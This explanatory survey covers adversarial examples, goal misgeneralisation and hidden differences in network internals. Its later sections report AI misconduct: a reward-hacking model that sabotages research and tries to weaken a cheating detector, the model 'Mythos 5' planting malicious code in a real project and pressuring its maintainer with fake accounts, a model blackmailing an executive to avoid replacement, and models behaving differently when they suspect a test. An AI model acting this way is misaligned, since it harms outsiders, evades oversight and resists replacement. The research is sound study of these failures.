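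Nakkiran also trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. Pixel values ran from −1 for black to +1 for white, and a simple rule can classify the squares correctly even if every pixel changes by 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it had fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to change its answer on almost every test image. The squares have no hidden pattern for an attacker to use, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

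He also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. For every robust feature, he points out, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on the whole data distribution, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. The thermometer functions f₀ and f₅₀ are an example, since they are identical wherever x₁ = x₂ but only f₅₀ is fragile. The definition therefore doesn't separate fragility in the data from fragility in the function a network happens to learn. The relabelling experiment is better evidence because it shows that new networks learn some of these features from the data.

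In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that bugs exist and said they had never claimed otherwise. A footnote in their original paper had already allowed for other causes. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because a bug-free network could still rely on useful patterns that an attacker can reverse.

Later work supports a mixed answer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained four extra copies of each network they attacked, from different random starts. They counted an alteration as a bug if it fooled the network but barely changed the copies' average answer. On CIFAR-10, about 40% of successful attacks were bugs when each pixel could change by at most 3/255 of the brightness range, but only 0.2% were when the limit was 8/255. Bugs seem to need smaller changes, while stronger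 attacks mostly exploit features that the copies share.

Small changes to an image also undo bugs, the adversarial examples that fool one network but not its copies, more easily than ordinary adversarial examples. Crawford and colleagues made such images and then applied small random rotations, crops and similar changes. The network went back to the right answer on 86% of them, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95% of the time.

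The usefulness of a non-robust feature may depend on how a network learns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that non-robust features taken from networks trained on labels were largely useless to networks trained without labels. The paper calls these features shortcuts of a training paradigm. If so, they are less a property of the data alone than the 2019 title suggests.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that adversarial examples arise from *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, which activate few features at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features that overlap with a target feature, and their effects add up, much as the pixels' contributions do in a linear model. In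 small networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a full-sized network, so their evidence there is indirect. They write that researchers still have no consensus on the mechanism.

### How much protection training gives

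The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the network the right answers to them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 image classifiers trained this way with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model got 93.6% of unaltered images right, and 75.3% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range. On ImageNet, 30 robust models averaged 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attacks limited to half that change.

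The best ordinary models scored 99.5% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 91.0% on unaltered ImageNet images. Part of their lead over robust models comes from their newer or larger designs. Robust models scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024, so later defences may do better.

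Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts, so attacks on language models usually search for effective wording instead. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden, such as dangerous instructions. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (October 2025), Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks and jailbreaks were still a major vulnerability of the leading AI systems.

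### When the meaning changes and the output does not

A model can also be too stable, giving the same output even when someone changes what the input means. This failure is called *excessive invariance*. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, designed an ImageNet classifier that they could run backwards to turn its internal numbers into an image. They took the numbers that determine the classifier's answer from one photograph and the rest from another, and made an image from the combination. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 categories as the first. A similar attack on a standard network produced nearly the same result.

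They blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. For example, a network that can recognise an animal from its fur may ignore its shape.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why defences against ordinary adversarial examples can make this problem worse. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different object in an image. A model that ignores all changes smaller than ε* may still be fooled by a larger but meaningless change, such as a slight shift of the whole picture, while a model that also ignores larger changes will miss some that matter. The conflict arises because adding up pixel differences is a poor measure of what people see. A measure that always matched human judgement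 would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier, because it could be used to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a digit classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could alter its correct answer. The researchers made changes within this limit that altered which digit people saw. The classifier's labels matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee was true, but it required the classifier to keep its original answer even when the changes made that answer wrong.

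A limit of 0.4 is very large, and digits are simple. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same conflict with photographs, but it was not yet visible because no model could resist changes of comparable size.

### Which mistakes models share

An adversarial example shows that a model classifies an input differently from people, but two models may still classify it the same way. For example, two networks might both label an altered image of a panda as a gibbon.

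Adversarial examples often *transfer*, so an input made to fool one model also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to non-robust features that the models share, and they tested the idea on five network designs. Attacks on the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from the relabelled images. Nakkiran's bugs fit the same pattern, since they didn't transfer and new networks learned nothing useful from them.

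Transfer is rarely complete, even between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Nakkiran's ordinary attacks produced the same wrong answer in a second network 52.1% of the time under one limit on the size of the change, and 82.5% under another. The two networks gave different answers on the remaining images. Networks of this design get about 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images right, so two of them can disagree on at most about 10% of those images. An attack aimed at one network can therefore expose differences that a test on randomly chosen ordinary images would mostly miss.

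Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%. For each pair, they took images that both models classified correctly, made adversarial examples for each model, and counted how often these fooled the other. They treated models as less similar when fewer examples transferred. Despite their similar accuracy, the models had different weaknesses, which depended most on the basic type of network. Convolutional networks, for example, tended to share weaknesses with each other more than with transformers. How a network first processes the image also mattered.

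If two systems compute the same function, every adversarial input for one must work on the other. A failure to transfer therefore proves that the systems compute different functions, but a successful transfer doesn't prove that they work in the same way. Gupta and colleagues make this precise with a network that turns an input x into a list of internal numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as w·φ(x). They build a second network by rotating the internal numbers and adjusting the weights w to compensate. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

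Changing the internal numbers directly can distinguish the two networks, even though no input can. Suppose an attacker finds the most harmful change to the first network's numbers and applies it to the second. If the rotation is random, the change is as likely to push the output in the opposite direction as in the intended one. The size of its effect averages about √(2/(πH)) of the original, or 2.5% when H is 1,000.

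Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Attacks that changed the images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the networks used to design them. Attacks that changed a network's internal numbers were much less successful on other networks, though those on the first layer sometimes transferred, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much at that layer.

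The same difference may explain why image attacks often fail to transfer between models that accept both images and text. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) tested more than 40 such models and found that images made to jailbreak some rarely worked on others. Some attacks transferred between two models that started from the same weights when one had trained for longer, but not between models that had learned to connect images and language by different training procedures. Gupta and colleagues suggest that an image affects the language part of such a model much as a direct change to its internal numbers would. In their tests, text attacks did transfer, with success rates from 0% to 100% on models not used to design the attack, and there were signs that they worked better on models built around the same language model. Two models can therefore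 share a weakness to text but not to images, so testing only one kind of input may give a misleading picture of how similar they are.

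## Goals and conduct in unusual contexts

Unlike an image classifier, which gives one answer to one picture, an *agent* takes a series of actions, each of which affects what it meets next. People often describe an agent by a purpose, such as "it seeks the coin" or "it avoids harm". These are still role descriptions, but they imply a lot about how the agent will behave in new situations. If it really seeks the coin, it should go after the coin even in places where nobody has watched it.

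### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a description of this kind on CoinRun, a simple arcade game. They trained an agent by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries out actions and those that lead to reward become more likely. The agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points. Nothing else earns points. A generator produces many different levels, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't work.

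In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers moved it to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. Agents trained from ten different random seeds behaved consistently. Seeking the coin and moving right had earned the same reward on every training level.

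"Moves right" is also only a hypothesis. If the agents were heading for a tall wall that faces left, that would explain the same runs, though further experiments favoured "moves right". The coin did have some effect, since the agents missed it less often than they would have missed an invisible one.

The same thing happened in other games. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the top right corner of a maze still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another mouse, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In a third game, the agent earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, but when there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the remaining chests, although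 the spare keys were worthless.

### When a failure is a failure of goal

An agent that misses the coin scores zero, whatever the reason. If it dies or gets stuck, it has failed through lack of skill. If it reaches the end of the level safely without the coin, it has pursued the wrong goal, which Langosco and colleagues call *goal misgeneralisation*. They consider this kind of failure potentially more dangerous, because an incompetent agent causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

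To define the difference, they compare two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One explanation is that the agent pursues some goal R. The other is that it is a "device", which follows some fixed rule d without pursuing anything. Each goal and each rule has a prior probability η, and the two explanations give the path these probabilities:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over goals

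p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over rules

Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the reward in the new setting is low and p_agt is higher than p_dev on average.

Suppose an agent can move in four directions and takes ten steps to the right. A rule that picks directions at random would produce this path about once in a million tries. If the goal "reach the right-hand wall" has a prior of 1 in 100 and would produce the path half the time, it contributes 0.005 to p_agt, which is far more. But the rule "always press right" produces the path every time, so it needs a prior of only 1 in 200 to match that. Obstacles that differ from level to level count against this rule, because an agent that only pressed right would run into them. Whether the goal or the rule better explains the agent's behavior therefore depends on the priors and on how varied the tests are.

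Varied training can prevent the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agents went after it far more reliably, and randomizing more levels helped further. The mouse was harder to correct. It kept relying on location until the cheese appeared at random across quite a large part of the maze.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few corrective levels may not be enough. Ordinary training maximises average reward. If the coin is out of place on 2% of levels, an agent that never collects it there loses only 0.2 points out of 10 on average, so training that gets close to the best average can still produce such an agent. They propose minimising the largest *regret* instead, which is the gap between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets.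 This agent's regret on a level with a moved coin is 10, however rare such levels are. They prove that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret.

In experiments in small grid worlds, regret-based training methods were more robust than ordinary ones, though they did not always find the policy that the theory describes. The theory's guarantee also covers only levels that the generator can produce. If the generator cannot move the coin, an agent that runs to the right will not have a large regret on any training level.

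### Two meanings of "it optimises for X"

"It optimises for X" can mean that a system behaves as if it were optimising for X, or that it internally evaluates its options by X. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) uses the second meaning. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Chan would call this a mechanistic definition.

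A bottle cap, an example from a 2018 forum post by Daniel Filan, keeps water in the bottle as if that were its aim, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. If the bottle cracks, the cap won't find another way to hold the water. A system that does search may find another way to achieve its objective when the first is blocked. Someone who knows that objective can then predict roughly what outcome the system will reach in a new situation, even without being able to predict how it will get there.

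Matthew Barnett objected in a 2020 post, *Malign Generalization Without Internal Search*, that a system can competently pursue the wrong thing without searching internally. He imagined a program that lands a spacecraft by choosing among learned rules of thumb. If the landing pad was always red in training, the program might learn to fire the thrusters according to where the red ground is. On a new planet with red rocks, it would steer skilfully to the wrong place and crash. This would be as bad as a crash caused by an optimiser, even though Hubinger's definition would not count the program as one.

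Critics like Barnett therefore prefer to define goals by the behaviour they best explain, as Langosco and colleagues' formula does. Alex Flint's 2020 post *The Ground of Optimization* offers another behavioural definition, under which a system optimises if it tends to reach a small set of outcomes from a wide range of starting points, even when it is disturbed along the way. The bottle cap fails this test as well, because spilled water doesn't return to the bottle, so a behavioural definition need not count everything useful as an optimiser.

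The mechanistic and behavioural definitions give different results when an agent's *world model*, its internal picture of its surroundings, is wrong. Suppose an agent scores its plans by whether they reach the coin, but can recognise a coin only when there is a wall behind it. When the coin is moved away from the wall, the agent still runs to the wall. Its objective is the coin by the mechanistic definition, and its picture of the level is mistaken. By the behavioural definition, its goal is the wall or the right-hand side, because that best explains where it goes. Langosco and colleagues mention a failure of recognition as a possible cause of the behaviour they saw.

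If someone improves the agent's vision and changes nothing else, the mechanistic description predicts that the agent will start to collect the coin, while a behavioural description fitted to its earlier runs predicts that it will still run right. If the agent's world model is so bad that it only bumps into walls, it no longer looks as if it optimises for anything, but it still evaluates plans by whether they get the coin. A defender of the behavioural definition can fit the goal to runs with improved vision as well, but must improve the vision first to get those runs.

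Finding a represented objective can also be hard. The CoinRun agents had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward during training. Langosco and colleagues found that the actor had learned a direction as its substitute for the coin, while the critic had learned a location. The critic's estimates do not choose the moves, so someone who read the agent's goal from them would have described the wrong part of the agent, even though the critic looks like the natural place to search for a stored objective.

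The mechanistic definition is more useful for predicting conduct in new situations when a system contains a search. It is too narrow to serve as a warning sign, because Barnett's lander contains no search and would go undetected.

### Narrow training that changes conduct elsewhere

Large language models have no single reward like the coin in a video game, and people describe them by dispositions such as "helpful" or "honest". *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that training on one narrow task can change such a disposition in unrelated contexts. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions,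 about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no misaligned answers.

In a control experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was as insecure as before, but the model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. So what the model learned depended on the user's request as well as the code. "Writes insecure code when asked for help" would have accurately described the first model on its training data, but few people would have predicted the remarks about enslaving humans from that description.

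A change in a model's behavior may appear only in some contexts. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on some of the programming tasks Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage research. When asked to work on the study's code, it tried in 12% of runs to weaken a tool for detecting cheating.

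The researchers then gave the model standard safety training using prompts like ordinary chats. Afterwards, it behaved well in chat-like tests but was still misaligned when it worked as an agent. More varied safety training worked better. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable also worked better, and stopped the cheating from leading to other misconduct, much as mentioning a security class had in Betley and colleagues' experiment. Developers or attackers can also train a model to change its behavior only when a rare cue appears, like the secret string in the spam filter example.

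### An attack the model called harmful

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

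In the worst run, the model failed with the intended methods and then attempted a *supply-chain attack*, planting harmful code in software that other people install. It submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI says no real-world harm resulted. During the run, the model called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

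One possible explanation is a faulty world model. Perhaps Mythos 5 avoids harming people but mistook a real person for a simulated one. If so, correcting the mistake should stop the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. In long tasks, a summary periodically replaces the model's record of its work, and the researchers edited the summary from the moment before the model submitted the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Then they either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet's responses, or asked it directly what it was doing.

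With about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued in all 25 runs. (No stops in 25 runs is compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11%, and the researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. The model could therefore read the summary and stop, and it usually did when told to, but not when given only the facts that made the attack wrong by its own account.

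A mistaken belief at the start cannot explain this result by itself, but the model's judgement may have changed during the run. When Järviniemi and colleagues repeated their question after each turn, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. In many runs, the models may never have made such a judgement at all. Across the models tested, the written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack.

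Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers to this question, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. In 34% it argued, circularly, that the exercise must have a solution and so the target must belong to the exercise. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of an artificial world. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

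Random mistakes would have gone in both directions. Less capable Anthropic models also gave fewer invalid reasons, so a lack of skill does not explain these errors well. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. This remains a hypothesis because they had no access to the training details.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that Mythos 5 was easier to deter before the attack than to stop once it had begun. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), a news report on the company's assessment, the model began the attack in 83% of replays. This fell to 13% when researchers edited its notes beforehand to warn that its actions could harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and explicit evidence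 that the developers were real raised this only to 5%. Anthropic called the effect "momentum", because the model concluded from its own progress notes that it had already checked its approach.

AISI made its edits late, when the model was about to submit the code, so its result is consistent with Anthropic's figures for an attack already under way. Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real did little to stop an attack it had already prepared, but warning it earlier made a large difference.

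Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between judgement and conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models in their main comparison frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said the attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three of the models.

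A model's answer to a question about an attack is poor evidence of what it will do during one. The question is a short request for a judgement, while the attack is the next step in a long task that has been going badly. Safety training may affect a model's responses to these two kinds of input differently, as it did in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment. AISI's evidence does not show how often answers and conduct differ in ordinary work, because all of it comes from hacking exercises with safeguards off.

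### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, and no other model did so in more than 8%.

Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 5.5 ever tried to deliver an attack, so by this measure alone they look equally safe. But in their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as the reason for not going ahead, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. If these stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 might attack if the target were easier, while Opus 5.5 might still decline.

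Opus 5.5 may also have behaved well because it suspected a test. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from this suspicion.

A model may behave differently when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company and could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was a test. This difference alone does not prove that the belief changed the behavior, because something else in a run could have affected both. However,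 Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they are aware of being evaluated.

Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. If a model believes its targets are fake, it may do things it would not do to real people. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly noted in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. The attacks still broke the rules of the exercise.

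Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to take misconduct seriously when a model believes its situation is simulated, because models also mistake real situations for simulations. Mythos 5 did so in July, and OpenAI has reported that 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic showed a model reasoning that it was in a simulation. A model that behaves badly only when it thinks nothing is real could therefore also behave badly in actual use.

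## Same outputs, different internal structure

Two systems can give the same output on every possible input and still differ inside, as Gupta and colleagues' rotated networks do. The difference can start to matter when developers change the systems themselves, which they often do by training them further, quantising them, or removing parts to make them cheaper to run.

Two networks can compute the same function but respond differently when their weights are changed. Suppose a network multiplies its input x by w₁ and the result by w₂, so it computes y = w₂w₁x. With weights (w₁, w₂) of either (1, 1) or (100, 0.01), it computes y = x for every number x. Adding 0.1 to the second weight turns (1, 1) into (1, 1.1), which computes 1.1x, and (100, 0.01) into (100, 0.11), which computes 11x. Rounding the original weights to one decimal place, a crude form of quantisation, leaves the (1, 1) network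 unchanged but turns 0.01 into 0, so the other network outputs 0 for every input.

Further training also makes their outputs differ. Suppose we train both networks to learn y = 2x, giving each one step of gradient descent on the example x = 1, y = 2. The step changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the other weight. With a step size of 0.01, the balanced network moves to (1.01, 1.01) and multiplies its input by about 1.02, slightly closer to 2. The lopsided network moves to (100.0001, 1.01) and multiplies its input by about 101.

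### Which weights give the same function

Multiplying w₁ by some number and dividing w₂ by the same number is a *weight symmetry*, a change to the weights that leaves the function unchanged. Larger networks have many weight symmetries. For example, one can swap two units in a layer along with their connections, copy a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies, or add a unit whose outgoing weights are all zero.

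In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every weight setting that fits a given dataset as well as possible in a two-layer linear network. Such a network computes W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are now matrices (tables of weights) and W₁x is the *hidden representation* of the input x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but not the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel.

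Training data constrain a network's parameters differently in different input directions. Suppose a network receives a parcel's weight and colour and must work out the postage, which depends only on weight. Weight varies in the data, so the network must handle it correctly. Colour also varies, but the network can either drop it immediately or carry it into the hidden layer and cancel it before the output. Some directions never vary in the data, such as the difference between two thermometers that always matched, and the data don't constrain how the network responds to them.

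Carrying colour forward is harmless until someone changes the network's weights. Let x be the parcel's weight and c a number for its colour. If the two hidden units hold x + 10c and 10c, and the output subtracts the second from the first, the result is x for every parcel. If the second unit's coefficient changes from −1 to −0.9, the output becomes x + c, so colour affects the postage. If the first layer had dropped colour, no change to the second layer could make the output depend on it.

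Even among networks that compute one and the same function on every input, the hidden representation can be almost anything. Braun and colleagues found weights for which the representations of the items in a small learning task, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. They then asked what would narrow the choice. Noise of variance σ² in the inputs gives an expected loss of

(σ²/2) ‖W₂W₁‖² + a constant,

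where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The weights enter only through their product, so networks with the same function suffer equally, whatever their hidden layers look like. Noise in the weights, suitably scaled, gives an expected loss that grows with

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X holds all the training inputs. This sum depends on the size of the hidden representation and of the output weights, which can differ between networks with the same function. In the networks that minimise it, the training data completely determine how similar the hidden representations of any two training inputs are.

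In the two-weight network, noise in x passes through both versions unchanged, since both multiply x by 1. But adding independent noise of variance σ² to each weight gives the multiplier w₁w₂ an average squared error of about σ²(w₁² + w₂²), which is 2σ² for weights (1, 1) and 10,000σ² for (100, 0.01).

The full theory covers only linear networks with two layers, but Braun and colleagues found similar effects in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They used symmetries to rescale its units, duplicate them or add idle ones without changing any output. When they added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the original. Duplication did less harm than the other changes because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. The original had been trained from small starting weights, so ordinary training may not produce the most lopsided solutions. The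 theory describes the possible solutions but doesn't predict which ones training will find.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's colour. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. The site then altered the networks behind those pictures to make the next generation. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

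Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rearranged the network that draws the skull into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a second network, with the same layout but random starting weights, to draw the same picture by gradient descent. The two skulls look identical. Each picture shows its network's output at every pixel, so it is a complete record of that network's behavior on the grid.

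Each unit's values across all the pixels also form an image, so the researchers could compare the networks unit by unit. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct images. The gradient-trained network contains many more, mostly disorderly patchworks, and the two sides are symmetric only in the final output, not in any of the 12 inner layers.

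Kumar and colleagues then varied single weights and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the gradient-trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull with no recognisable pattern and almost always broke its symmetry. The researchers printed the series of images they thought showed each network at its best and published the rest online. They saw the same contrast with two other Picbreeder images.

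The gradient-trained network has a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because separate parts produce what one part could have produced, such as the two matching sides of the face, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*. The evolved network is orderly, probably because its ancestors drew symmetric shapes long before any of them drew a skull.

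So the same picture can come from two very different structures, which respond differently when their weights change. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that large language models also have fractured representations, and that these limit creativity and further learning. Their direct evidence is thin. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 gets such sums right, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it could have either one unified way of adding or separate ones that cover more cases. This ambiguity also makes their conjecture hard to confirm from a model's answers once the model has stopped making such mistakes.

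Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) give some grounds for optimism in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on data from five hidden processes running side by side. Each combination of the five outputs appeared as one of 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that it had parts. A network needs 2 dimensions per process, or 10 in all, to track the processes separately, and 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track them jointly. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activity. With joint tracking, it would have taken 135 to account for the same share.

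The transformers tended towards separate tracking even when it made their predictions worse. When Shai and colleagues replaced some of the tokens at random, separate tracking lost useful information. The networks' representations still shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and only later expanded to recover it.

These results do not refute Kumar and colleagues, who suggest that a network trained on many skulls might come to treat symmetry as one regularity. Shai and colleagues designed their data to have separable parts and trained their networks on many examples of those parts. They measured activity without changing any weights, so they did not test whether a factored network holds up better when its weights are changed.

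### What a model learns next

Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and its effect can depend on which model is fine-tuned. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes one example, *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues discovered and named. A "teacher" model that prefers a certain animal writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers filter out any mention of the animal. A "student" model trained on the numbers then develops the same preference.

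*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes a similar result in a small network. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits using ten of its outputs, leaving three spare. A student trained only to match the spare outputs got more than 50% of test digits right, compared with 10% for guessing.

A short argument explains why a shared starting model helps. Let the student start with the weights θ and let the teacher have θ + Δ, where Δ is small. Let J(x) be the table of how much each output on input x changes when each weight changes slightly. The two models' outputs on x then differ by about J(x)Δ. One small step of gradient descent towards the teacher's output, with squared error as the loss, changes the student's weights by a positive multiple of J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ, where ᵀ swaps the table's rows and columns. To see whether this moves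 the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ J(x)ᵀ J(x) Δ = ‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is never negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, even if x has nothing to do with animals. If the student started from different weights, its table J(x) would differ from the teacher's and the argument would no longer hold. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started independently.

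Tang and colleagues later found that a shared start helps but is not necessary. They trained many students from Pythia, a family of small open language models, and compared them with control students whose teachers had no preference. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students gave the animal a higher probability than any control, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% exceeded every control, with a median rise of 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's full table of next-token probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage.

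The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. In one setting, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the prompt began with the same standard introduction as in training, but in 12.9% without it. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a small add-on called a low-rank adapter. Tang and colleagues produced the effect in a small Pythia model without an adapter, and they dispute that one is needed.

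Models with different starting weights usually differ in their outputs too, so these experiments do not compare models that behave the same. Research on *unlearning*, which is further training meant to remove some knowledge or skill from a model, comes closer. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had never been taught the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether behaving this way is enough to show that the knowledge or skill has been removed.

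Researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the difference was close to zero. They also trained a third model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. When they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at similar rates. The result was the same for models that had supposedly lost multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

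The outputs matched very closely but not exactly. The small remaining differences are unlikely to explain why the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, because the network that started from random weights had also matched the English-only model closely and did not relearn quickly. The bilingual model had probably kept much of its internal machinery for Korean, and training had only stopped that machinery from affecting the output.

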